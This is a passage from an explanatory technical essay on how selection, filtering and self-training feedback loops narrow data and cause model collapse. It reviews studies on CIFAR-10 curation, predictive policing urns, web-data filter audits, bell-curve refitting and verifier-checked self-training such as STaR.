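Putting the pass rate in place of e^r gives the rule for the three-group pool.

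A small K makes selection weaker, since the factor can never exceed K. If the team picked between pairs of problems from the three-group pool (K = 2), the hard group would still shrink toward zero, but more slowly. It would fall to 3.2% after one round and 0.2% after three, instead of 1.4% and 0.02%.

### Why the average rises and variety falls

For the pool, the gain from one round has an exact formula:

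new average = old average + variance / old average

The first round adds 0.072/0.70, or 0.103. If every problem had the same pass rate, the variance would be zero and selection would add nothing.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a version for any reward that has an upper limit, r*. Each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

The average of e^r can never exceed e^r*, so the total gain is finite however many rounds there are. The sum of the variances must therefore be finite too, which is possible only if the variances shrink towards zero. The loop relies on differences in reward between samples to raise the average reward, and those differences shrink as it runs.

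In the limit, every remaining sample has the highest reward the first generator could produce, and samples that tie for the top keep their original proportions. If the easy group contained two kinds of problem, both with a pass rate of 0.9, the loop would preserve the ratio between them. In theory, then, selection removes only variety related to the score, but this can still be a lot of variety because scores are related to many things nobody meant to measure.

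There is a close link to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models to produce what people prefer. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original distribution. The best solution multiplies the original density by e^(r/β) and rescales it. With large K, each round of selection multiplies the density by e^r, so t rounds multiply it by e^(tr). The two results are identical when β = 1/t.

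Ten rounds of selection therefore match RLHF with a penalty weight β of 0.1, and a hundred rounds match a β of 0.01. In RLHF, a developer chooses β to stop the model from drifting too far, but in a selection loop the penalty gets weaker with every round without anyone deciding it should.

### Ten rounds of selected images

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and selected 2,500 to train the generator's next version. The rewards came from a separate image classifier with 92.4% accuracy.

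In one run, the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. The generator collapsed to producing planes alone.

In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest probability for any class. The class shares became more and more uneven, even though this reward doesn't name a class. A classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so selecting images by confidence also favors those classes. Three independent runs gave similar curves. The same could happen in any data loop that keeps the examples its model is most confident about.

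The narrowing would have been hard to notice from single images. Precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, went up. But a measure that compares the whole set of generated images with the whole set of real ones got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the uneven classes.

They then repeated the confidence run, adding two real photos for each selected image in every round. The class shares stayed close to uniform, and the average reward rose at first, then levelled off.

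### How much the real data guarantees

Let λ be the number of selected samples per real sample, which was ½ in that last run. Real data makes up 1/(1 + λ) of each round's training set. A class that makes up 10% of the real data therefore can't fall below 10%/(1 + λ) of the training set, or 6.7% when λ is ½, no matter how strict the selection is. A single class can still grow to 40% if the other nine all fall to 6.7%.

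Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on total drift, measured as the KL divergence of the current generator from the real data:

drift ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided that λ < 1/(K − 1)

The condition means that selected samples must make up less than 1/K of the training data. If a person chooses one picture from every four, that share is a quarter. If selected pictures then make up 10% of the data, the limit is 0.41, and no kind of picture can ever become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in the real data. Choosing from larger sets makes selection stronger, so the permitted share is smaller.

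The CIFAR-10 run with real photos meets the condition only if K was 2. Ferbach and colleagues don't give K for that run, but they kept one image in twenty, which suggests K was larger. The theorem therefore probably doesn't guarantee the even class shares, though they are an encouraging experimental result.

### More than one reward

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether selection has to end in a single kind of output. It analyses a loop with two rewards and no real data. Each pick uses reward 1 with probability q and reward 2 otherwise, as if it came from one of two groups of users with different tastes.

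They show that the generator can keep both groups' favourites indefinitely, provided the favourites do not overlap and each reward gives clearly lower scores to the other's favourites. The long-run share of reward 1's favourites is then close to q. For example, suppose q is 0.3, a reward's favourites are the samples within 0.1 of its maximum, and each reward scores the other's favourites about 3 points below its own maximum. Their formulas then put the long-run share between 25% and 32%.

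With two rewards, the share of outputs that score highest under neither still shrinks towards zero, by at least a fixed factor each round. The proof assumes that none of these outputs scores highest under the mixture of the two rewards either. Under that assumption, outputs that score fairly well on both rewards but highest on neither disappear along with the bad ones. A second reward would preserve hard cases only if it gave them some of its highest scores.

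Other studies relax different assumptions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) covers raters who disagree with each other, and proves that the loop stabilizes if each round includes enough reference data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) covers several models that train on each other's outputs. Such systems can amplify, weaken or even reverse the effect of well-meant human selection, according to the summary in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). That paper adds another loop, in which the model's outputs gradually change people's preferences and therefore the reward.

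### Police records and the urn model

Narrowing can also happen without generated data, when a system gathers real observations only where it has found something before.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the software uses the new records in its next decision.

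The basic model has one officer and two regions, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching region. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other region that day add no balls.

If the regions have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. The software therefore never detects that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

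If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols going to B is certain to approach 100%. This may take a very long time because the old records stay in the urn. The ratio of black to red balls grows roughly in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power of 0.1, so an urn that starts with 100 of each would need about 100,000 red balls before black outnumbered red by two to one. If each round's data replaced the last, as in the three-group pool, the same two rates would lead to a two-to-one ratio in eight rounds.

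Larger differences take effect faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. They started the urn with the city's past records and gave each record a 1% chance of vanishing each day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. The region with the most records had 3.69 incidents a day, and the region with the second most had 2.82. A proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier region, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. The result was the same when they paired the busiest region with a randomly chosen one, which had 2.36 incidents a day but only 7 past records, compared with 609 for the busiest region.

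Including crimes reported by residents helps, because those reports come in regardless of where the police patrol. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the urn formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier of the top two regions, which is much closer to 56.7%. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues point out that real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

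Their correction is to throw away discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If region A gets 90% of the patrols, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. On any given day, the chance of adding a ball is then:

- for A: (A's share of patrols) × (A's crime rate) × (B's share of patrols)
- for B: (B's share of patrols) × (B's crime rate) × (A's share of patrols)

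Both lines contain the same two shares, so the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio of the true crime rates. Keeping every record but weighting each by 1 divided by the chance of a patrol would have a similar effect, and survey researchers have long used such weights.

With the correction, the simulated urns settled near the right split. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to the records going into PredPol, a commercial policing system, without changing the software. PredPol's predictions then varied a lot around the right split. The method needs at least some patrols in every region, because weighting cannot recover crimes that nobody recorded.

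### What one round of filtering removes

Developers of large models usually score the documents and images they scrape from the web and leave out those with low scores. Several audits have measured how much one round of this filtering changes a dataset.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined a common filter for image-caption pairs that uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well a caption matches an image. They ran it on 12.8 million pairs from a public web collection and kept the top 30%. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 48% of English captions passed the filter, compared with about 20% of captions in other languages. These rates imply that the English share of captions rose from 35.5% before filtering to about 57% after.

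Among images with one detectable face, face-recognition software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which filtering removes a higher proportion of a group that is already less common. Filtering was also more likely to remove captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" than captions with other identity words.

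But the filter didn't always favour the majority. It kept about 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", twice the overall rate, and it kept images that CLIP associated with white faces less often than those it associated with Black faces. The group labels come from keywords and imperfect software, and some of the differences may exist because some websites have better captions.

A stricter cutoff can remove whole categories. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited a model that predicts how attractive people will find an image. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on data selected with this score. About 1.2 billion images in the resulting collection score at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 reach 6.5, a cutoff that researchers often use for "high quality". Taylor and colleagues also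 scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, including these:

| Museum department | Images | Scoring 6 or more | Scoring 6.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 60 |
| American Wing | 12,292 | 474 | 49 |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 7 | 0 |
| Egyptian art | 13,269 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 15 | 0 |
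| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |

Five departments hold 45% of the images but supplied 97% of those scoring 6 or more. This may be partly because the model gives flat, realistic pictures higher scores than photographs of objects. Images of European sculpture and decorative arts also scored poorly, with only one of 37,709 reaching 6.5. In a separate art collection, 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, but only one of 762 works by Pablo Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings did.

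Text filters have similar effects. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) tested 16 filters on web text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and in the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. The paper also found that these texts made up about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large public training dataset of web text, but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value, a thirtyfold drop. These figures are rough because the classifier used to identify the texts made many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample of texts it had identified in another dataset, they saw features of the language in fewer than half.

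Whose pages are removed depends heavily on which score is used. *AboutMe* (2024) compared ten filters on web pages whose creators had described themselves. One quality classifier, set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, removed 33% of those by home inspectors. An English-detection filter kept 99% of all pages, but it was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some expected biases didn't appear. The filters were generally more likely to keep pages by individuals than pages by organisations, and their scores had no significant link to a country's wealth.

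These audits counted what the filters removed, but they didn't train models to see how much the removed text matters. Developers use the filters because they often improve benchmark results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that the improvement comes from removing the worst data, and that the remaining text doesn't particularly resemble the high-quality examples used to train the classifier. The classifiers also pick up irrelevant features, such as length and style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), an "educational" classifier gave text a higher score after it was reworded to sound like Wikipedia. A low cutoff could therefore remove much of the junk, while a high cutoff would mostly select for style and subject.

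Running the same filter again with the same cutoff would remove nothing more. For the losses to multiply as in the three-group pool, new data has to come from the examples that passed, or the next filter has to be trained on them. Parts of such a loop already exist. Ferbach and colleagues note that the data selected for attractiveness includes AI-generated images, and Taylor and colleagues found that researchers use the same score to judge the pictures that new models produce. A generator that made only realistic landscapes and portraits would score well.

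### When the model gets better at hard cases

The three-group arithmetic assumes that the model doesn't improve, although improving it is the purpose of the loop. Suppose instead that the pass rate on hard problems rises from 0.1 in the first round to 0.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third. On medium problems it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.85, and on easy ones it stays at 0.9. The hard group's share still falls from 10% to 1.4%, then 0.67% and finally 0.60%. The final share is nearly thirty times the 0.02% it would have been without any learning. The group loses share even in the third round because its pass rate of 0.8 is still below the pool's average. Its share can recover only if the model becomes better than average at hard problems.

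The result is quite different if the team returns to the original pool every round instead of building a new one from the survivors. With the third-round pass rates, hard problems would make up 9.1% of the solved problems from the original mix, almost their full share. The early loss would then be temporary, as long as the model improves on hard problems. Only 1.4% of the problems in its first training set would be hard, so that improvement would depend a lot on how much practice on easier problems helps.

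## What training on generated data adds, and when checking it helps

A model that trains on its own output can lose hard cases even without the kind of selection rule that removed them in the loops described so far. Researchers call this model collapse, and it can happen even when the model is as simple as a bell curve.

### Refitting a bell curve

We can model training on generated data by drawing n numbers from a normal distribution and computing their mean and variance. The normal distribution with that mean and variance represents the trained model. We then draw n new numbers from it, discard the old ones, refit the distribution to the new numbers, and repeat.

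Because no sample matches its source exactly, any single estimate of the variance comes out a little high or low, even though the usual formula, which divides by n − 1, is right on average. The next round draws its data from a distribution with the estimated variance, so the errors multiply. An estimate 10% too high followed by one 10% too low leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original variance. Over endless rounds of such errors, the variance goes to zero. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* and credit the result to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

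With n numbers per round, the variance typically shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(n − 1) each round. With 100 numbers, 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and 13% after 200. With 10,000 numbers, the same losses take about a hundred times as many rounds.

Rare content is the most likely to disappear when models train on generated data. A group that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a model that only reproduces its training sample can't bring the group back. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how a language model that repeatedly trains on its own output, with no more real text, ends up putting all the probability on one outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so an outcome that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of eventually vanishing.

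The original language-model result dates from 2023 and 2024. Shumailov and colleagues were the first to formalise model collapse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), and they demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, which was very small even then. They traced the damage to three sources of error. Samples are finite, a type of model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best model of that type. A real language model can go wrong in more ways than the bell curve, which suffers only from finite samples.

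### Why keeping the old data helps

Now keep every round's numbers and fit each new curve to the whole pool. At round t the new batch is only about 1/t of the pool, and the expected variance changes by a factor of

1 − 1/(n × t²)

The losses shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. With 100 numbers per round, the total loss is about 1.6%, however long the loop runs. Under replacement, each round adds a loss of the same typical size, so the total grows without limit. Qiao and colleagues credit the accumulation result to Kazdan and colleagues. It agrees with the earlier finding that test error levels off when data accumulate.

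Accumulation works here even though real data become a smaller and smaller part of the pool. This does little harm because each new batch differs from the pool only by random error. If the batches have a consistent bias, keeping the old data is much less protective.

### Models that exaggerate their training data

Taori and Hashimoto, whose nurse-and-doctor example showed how a classifier can exaggerate a majority, also ran the loop on real datasets. In one test, a model labelled photos of people doing things such as cooking. For activities that skewed female, 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first trained model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Each round added 5,000 photos to an initial 50,000, and the model labelled 80% of the new ones. After 16 rounds it predicted "female" 97% of the time, although people had supplied about half of all the labels in the pool. When the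 model labelled only half of the new photos, the final figure was still 95%. Its predictions for activities that skewed male also became more male.

A classifier of small images was far more stable. Half of its images showed dogs, and when the model labelled 80% of the new data, the dog share of its predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the dataset was growing, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the drift.

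The two models differed in how well their outputs matched the mix of labels they had trained on. Always picking the most likely answer is a kind of selection, since it removes the less likely ones. Taori and Hashimoto saw this effect in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, when they compared beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable words. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 12 rounds, the average number per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling.

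Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data lowered the beam-search figure to 0.8, because an overfitted model behaves more like a sampler. It also made the text less coherent and raised the rate of memorised text from 11% to 25%. Switching to sampling is simpler, but developers can easily overlook it because few people think of a generation setting as a decision about data.

### One word, several meanings

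Some papers say that accumulating data prevents collapse, and others say that mixing in real data doesn't. Both can be right, because they are using the word differently. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from inconsistent definitions. The bell curve gives different answers under different definitions:

| Meaning of "collapse" | Each round replaces the last | Data accumulate |
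| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance falls to zero | Yes | No |
| Expected error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Results are worse than with real data alone | Yes | Yes, slightly |

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses "model collapse" in a sense close to the one in the last row. It proves that the harm generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The harm here is lost performance, which doesn't imply that the model becomes useless or that its outputs all become the same.

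*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to averaging over many imagined runs, since a developer usually trains a large model only once. The bell curve example supports this objection. Under replacement, any given run is certain to collapse, but the variance averaged over all possible runs never changes, because a few runs with enormous variance offset the rest.

None of these definitions quite fits hard cases, because a rare group can disappear with hardly any change in variance or average error.

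### Keeping the samples nearest a target

Qiao and colleagues added a selection rule to the bell curve fitted to accumulating data. In each round, the current curve generates candidates, and a fixed share of them, those closest to a target point, join the pool. The next curve is then fitted to the whole pool. Qiao and colleagues prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though all the old data stays in the pool.

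A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the target is the true mean and the rule keeps the nearest half of the candidates. The kept half has only 14% of the candidates' variance, so selection removes 86% of it. The first round adds one such batch to one real batch, and the pool's variance drops to (100% + 14%)/2 = 57%. In general, round t multiplies the variance by

1 − ψ/(t + 1)

with ψ = 0.86 in this example. Without selection, the loss in each round was proportional to 1/t², and the losses had a finite sum. Here they are proportional to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though slowly. The result is a power law: after many rounds, the variance is roughly proportional to t^(−ψ), so each doubling of the number of rounds removes about 45% of what is left.

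This might seem to contradict the CIFAR-10 run by Ferbach and colleagues, in which two real photos for each selected image kept the classes nearly even. The difference is that their real share stayed fixed, while under accumulation it dwindles. The table compares the two for the one-dimensional example. The last column replaces the data each round but always makes 10% of the new training set real:

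| Rounds | Real share, accumulating | Variance, accumulating without selection | Variance, accumulating with selection | Variance, fixed 10% real with selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9% | 98% or more | 14% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 98% or more | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 98% or more | 0.3% | 11% |

With the fixed share, the variance can't fall below a tenth of the original, because the real samples alone supply that much in every round. At 50% real, the variance would settle at 54% of the original. Accumulation looks slightly better at ten rounds, so a short experiment could easily lead someone to choose the wrong policy for a long-running loop.

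As the training pool grows, the share of real data stays constant only if someone keeps adding real data or gives the existing real data more weight. Extra weight preserves the share but doesn't add rare cases that the original sample missed.

Two other papers support keeping a steady supply of real data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse groups of models that train on each other's output and on real data in every round. Near an equilibrium, small disturbances die out if the weight on synthetic data is low enough, and this limit falls as the models become more sensitive to each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that collapse depends on whether any unstable source feeds into a model, directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic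 data without collapsing if that data comes from a model with a stable data supply of its own. Neither result covers a selection rule that favours one target.

Qiao and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed target, normally distributed data, and a loop that starts near the target and stays there. They also simulated 200 rounds on several distributions that weren't normal, including uneven mixtures and distributions with long tails. Accumulation alone left between 95% and 104% of the original spread, but with selection only 1% to 14% remained. Generating five times as many samples per round made no real difference.

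Small groups fared better than the overall spread in these simulations. In an uneven mixture with 300 samples per round, the smallest group had a weight of 17% when selected samples were added to the old data, compared with 21% without selection. When selected samples replaced the old data, its weight fell to zero.

### A checker with only part of the picture

A developer creates a target point whenever a rule keeps the generated examples that most resemble a set of trusted data. Qiao and colleagues were concerned with hospitals and banks that can't pool their records, so each would have to check generated data against its own small and unrepresentative collection.

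Suppose a hospital treats mostly adults. A correct record of a rare childhood disease would look very different from anything in its files, and so would a garbled record. A rule that discards records too different from those files would discard both. A broader collection might include records of a few similar children, which would make the correct record look plausible while the garbled one still looked wrong.

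To test this on images, they trained an image generator on 50,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures, then split those pictures unevenly among ten parties to use as reference sets. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 200,000 candidates, a selection rule picked 50,000 of them to add to a pool, and the next generator trained on 50,000 random images from the pool. The real images never entered the pool, which made this a harsher test than ordinary accumulation. They repeated the experiment with STL-10, another set of objects and animals, and CelebA, a set of faces.

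The table gives recall, the share of real images that lie within the region covered by generated ones. It is a measure of coverage:

| How the rule chose images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Nearest the centre of the local reference | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the local reference's covariance | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Using one averaged reference | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
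| Using scores from all ten parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing images near the local centre gave much lower recall than choosing at random, but on STL-10 and the face dataset it gave higher recall. A partial reference therefore doesn't always reduce recall. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces share so much structure that even a biased set of them is informative. That doesn't explain the higher recall on STL-10, where the overall match to the real images got worse.

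Both shared methods had higher recall than random selection on every dataset. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. In the better method, each of the ten parties scores a candidate image by how much it helps or hurts the match with that party's own data. The method then picks a set of images that serves all ten parties, giving less credit each time an image serves the same party again. The other method builds one average distribution from the ten parties' data and scores candidates against that average. The parties exchange intermediate distributions, so none has to share its raw images.

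The reference data seem to matter more than the selection rule. When every party held a representative sample of CIFAR-10, the standard selection rules slowed the decline. When the samples were uneven, the same rules did worse than random selection at producing images that matched the real ones. In an extreme case where the reference contained only planes, the training set quickly filled with planes. A shared reference can also fail if most parties have the same gap in their data.

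Qiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text. They repeatedly trained Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on its own news summaries, keeping those that shared the most words with a set of technology reports. The resulting model did worse on other topics than a model trained on randomly chosen summaries.

### What a good check adds

A check can also supply information that the generator lacks, such as which of its answers are accurate. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, where a program can measure the error of any answer exactly. The model produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, and at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% from a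 model that produced a single answer.

The paper's earlier version, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), reports that training on 10 million unchecked generated examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, produced a model less accurate than the generator. The results improved steadily as the check improved. The check didn't have to be very good for the new model to become more accurate than its generator, which happened at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect check.

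A theorem explains why a mediocre check can be enough. Consider a task with two possible labels, where a generator labels real inputs and gets a fraction p of them wrong. Let c be the chance that the checker keeps a correct label and w the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

p < c / (c + w)

and gets everything wrong if p is above that limit. The condition just means that more correct labels than wrong ones survive the check. With no check, c = w and the limit is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

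The theorem uses one pair of values, c and w, for all inputs with the same true label, but a real checker may be much worse on unusual inputs. Suppose the generator gets 40% of a rare group wrong, and the checker keeps 20% of the correct labels there but 40% of the wrong ones. The limit for that group would be 33%, which is below the generator's 40% error rate, so most of the surviving labels would be wrong even if the checker worked well on average. A team should therefore measure a checker's errors separately for each group it cares about.

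A more capable model is not always a better checker. Feng and colleagues generated news summaries with Llama-2 and got worse results when the stronger Llama-3 selected among them than when Llama-2 did.

### How little outside help is enough

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) examines how much outside data a training loop needs to keep improving. In the paper's setup, a model attempts every problem in a fixed set several times, and a perfect check picks out the correct answers. Problems the model never solves go to an outside source, such as a person, that answers at least a fraction β of them correctly. The model's correct answers and all the outside answers, right or wrong, join the training data.

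They prove that any β above zero is enough for the model to become as accurate as desired on those problems. If one outside answer in ten is correct and there are 7,000 problems, their formulas guarantee 95% accuracy after 58 rounds of about 170 attempts per problem. This guarantee holds with at least 98% probability.

The outside source solves a fraction β of the remaining failures in each round, so the set of unsolved problems keeps shrinking. Once a correct answer is in the training data, the model sometimes reproduces it. These copies pass the check and build up until they outnumber the earlier wrong answers, even if nobody checks the outside answers.

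The assumption that matters most for hard cases is that β never falls. The outside source must keep solving the same fraction of the remaining problems, even when everyone has failed all of them so far. If the last 2% are beyond it, the theorem doesn't apply to them. Amin and colleagues accept that people answering the remaining problems from scratch would solve fewer and fewer, but argue that a better model could help by giving them nearly correct solutions to fix. The theorem also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, and its guarantee doesn't extend to new problems.

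Their experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024, and the school maths problems from GSM8k. To stand in for an outside source, they ran the original model with a fixed budget of 56,000 attempts per round, which allowed more tries per problem as the number of failures fell. The table shows the share of correct answers after five rounds:

| Training data in each round | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, at least one of eight | Test problems |
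| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 21.0% | 62.6% | 21.9% |
| All of the model's answers | 13.9% | 39.3% | 15.3% |
| Correct answers only | 49.7% | 72.8% | 37.1% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to random problems | 54.2% | 78.3% | 42.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 57.4% | 84.3% | 44.6% |

Training on the model's own answers lowered performance when the answers were unchecked and raised it substantially when they were checked. Adding answers from outside the model helped further, and choosing them for problems the model had failed mattered most for the share of problems solved at least once. One round of training on human-written solutions gave a test score of 36.9%, about the same as training on the model's own checked answers.

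Those gains cover only five rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied longer training in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In a test with handwritten digits, a generator trained on checked images for 40 rounds still made clear digits, while one trained on unchecked images lost quality and variety. But in their mathematical analysis, which uses linear regression, the early gains eventually stop. In the long run, the model's estimate moves to the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer built into the verifier's judgments.

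This is close to what Qiao and colleagues proved about the target point, although Yi and colleagues present it as a way out of collapse. Reaching that point is an improvement if the verifier is accurate, but the model will leave out any part of the range that the verifier leaves out.

The amount of generated data also affects how long the gains last. *Spend Wisely* (2025) filtered generated data with reward scores. When every round used the same amount of data, performance improved and then declined. Increasing the amount each round generally gave steadier progress, though some of those runs also declined after very long training.

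### A loop without outside information

The most direct evidence against self-training comes from Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They used OLMo-2, a family of open language models, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters, so their results can't be put down to a toy model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on it. It started each text from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. Scores are averages over six benchmarks, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts its original training text, so lower is better:

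| Start of each text | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Nothing | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3 real tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 64 real tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

After three rounds, every version was one to two points worse on both measures. Training on a billion tokens of real text instead raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training method didn't cause the declines.

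Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering, but only on the 7B model and for a single round. The model wrote three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model itself. The scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, against 59.5 without filtering. No filter improved on the original model's 59.9, and perplexity on the original text rose in all three cases. Their conclusion that performance degraded under every condition is slightly too strong, since the middle third matched the original model's score.

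These results don't really conflict with the successes of Feng and Amin, because the loops had different ingredients:

| Study | What the model generates | What does the checking | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers to real questions | Exact solutions or another model | Better than the generator if the check is good enough |
| Amin and colleagues | Answers to a fixed set of problems | An answer key, with some outside answers added | Large gains over five rounds |
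| Yi and colleagues | Whole images, in the digit test | An external verifier | Early gains, then a pull towards the verifier's view |
| Qiao and colleagues | Whole images | Resemblance to part of the real data | On CIFAR-10, often worse than random selection |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Whole documents | The model's own perplexity | No gain |

Unlike the model's own perplexity, an answer key contains information that the model doesn't have. The eigenvalue test had already shown that a model's confidence can be useless for picking out its best answers, so it isn't surprising that Nakamura and colleagues' filters failed. They reach much the same conclusion, attributing the successes reported elsewhere to pipelines that bring in outside knowledge.

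What the model generates also matters. If it just answers real questions, coverage shrinks only when the check discards the answers to some of them. If it generates whole images or documents, the inputs themselves can become less varied.

Nakamura and colleagues looked for such a loss and found no consistent link between the diversity of the generated text and the benchmark scores. They blame poor quality instead. In paired comparisons, GPT-4o rated the original text above the 7B model's unprompted first-round text 86% of the time, and above its third-round text 98% of the time. But they measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between all pairs of texts. A topic that makes up 1% of the texts appears in only about 2% of the pairs, so it could vanish with almost no effect on the average.

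Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee that coverage will grow. Amin and colleagues also trained Gemma on 374 programming problems, keeping only solutions that passed the tests. After five rounds, the success rate on a single attempt had risen from 22.7% to 62.6%, but coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, had fallen from 69.8% to 69.0%. Adding outside answers for the problems the model failed raised coverage to 84.0%.

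## How hard problems drop out of self-training

When Amin and colleagues trained Gemma on its own correct programs, its success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but it solved slightly fewer problems when given 32 attempts at each. This method is common in maths, coding and theorem proving. The model writes k solutions to every problem in a fixed set, and a check discards those with a wrong final answer. The developers fine-tune the model on the rest, then have the new model attempt the same problems.

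A problem adds to a round's training data only if the model solves it, so hard problems can drop out of the data even though nobody removes them from the problem set.

### Where the method comes from

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, accuracy reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to give answers directly.

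The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because failures gave it nothing to learn from. The team therefore showed the model the right answer to each problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had produced it without help. These hints raised the share of CommonsenseQA training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy to 72.5%. They helped much less on the maths problems in GSM8K, where hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the problems, more than 70% stayed out of the training data, and accuracy went from 10.1% to 10.7%.

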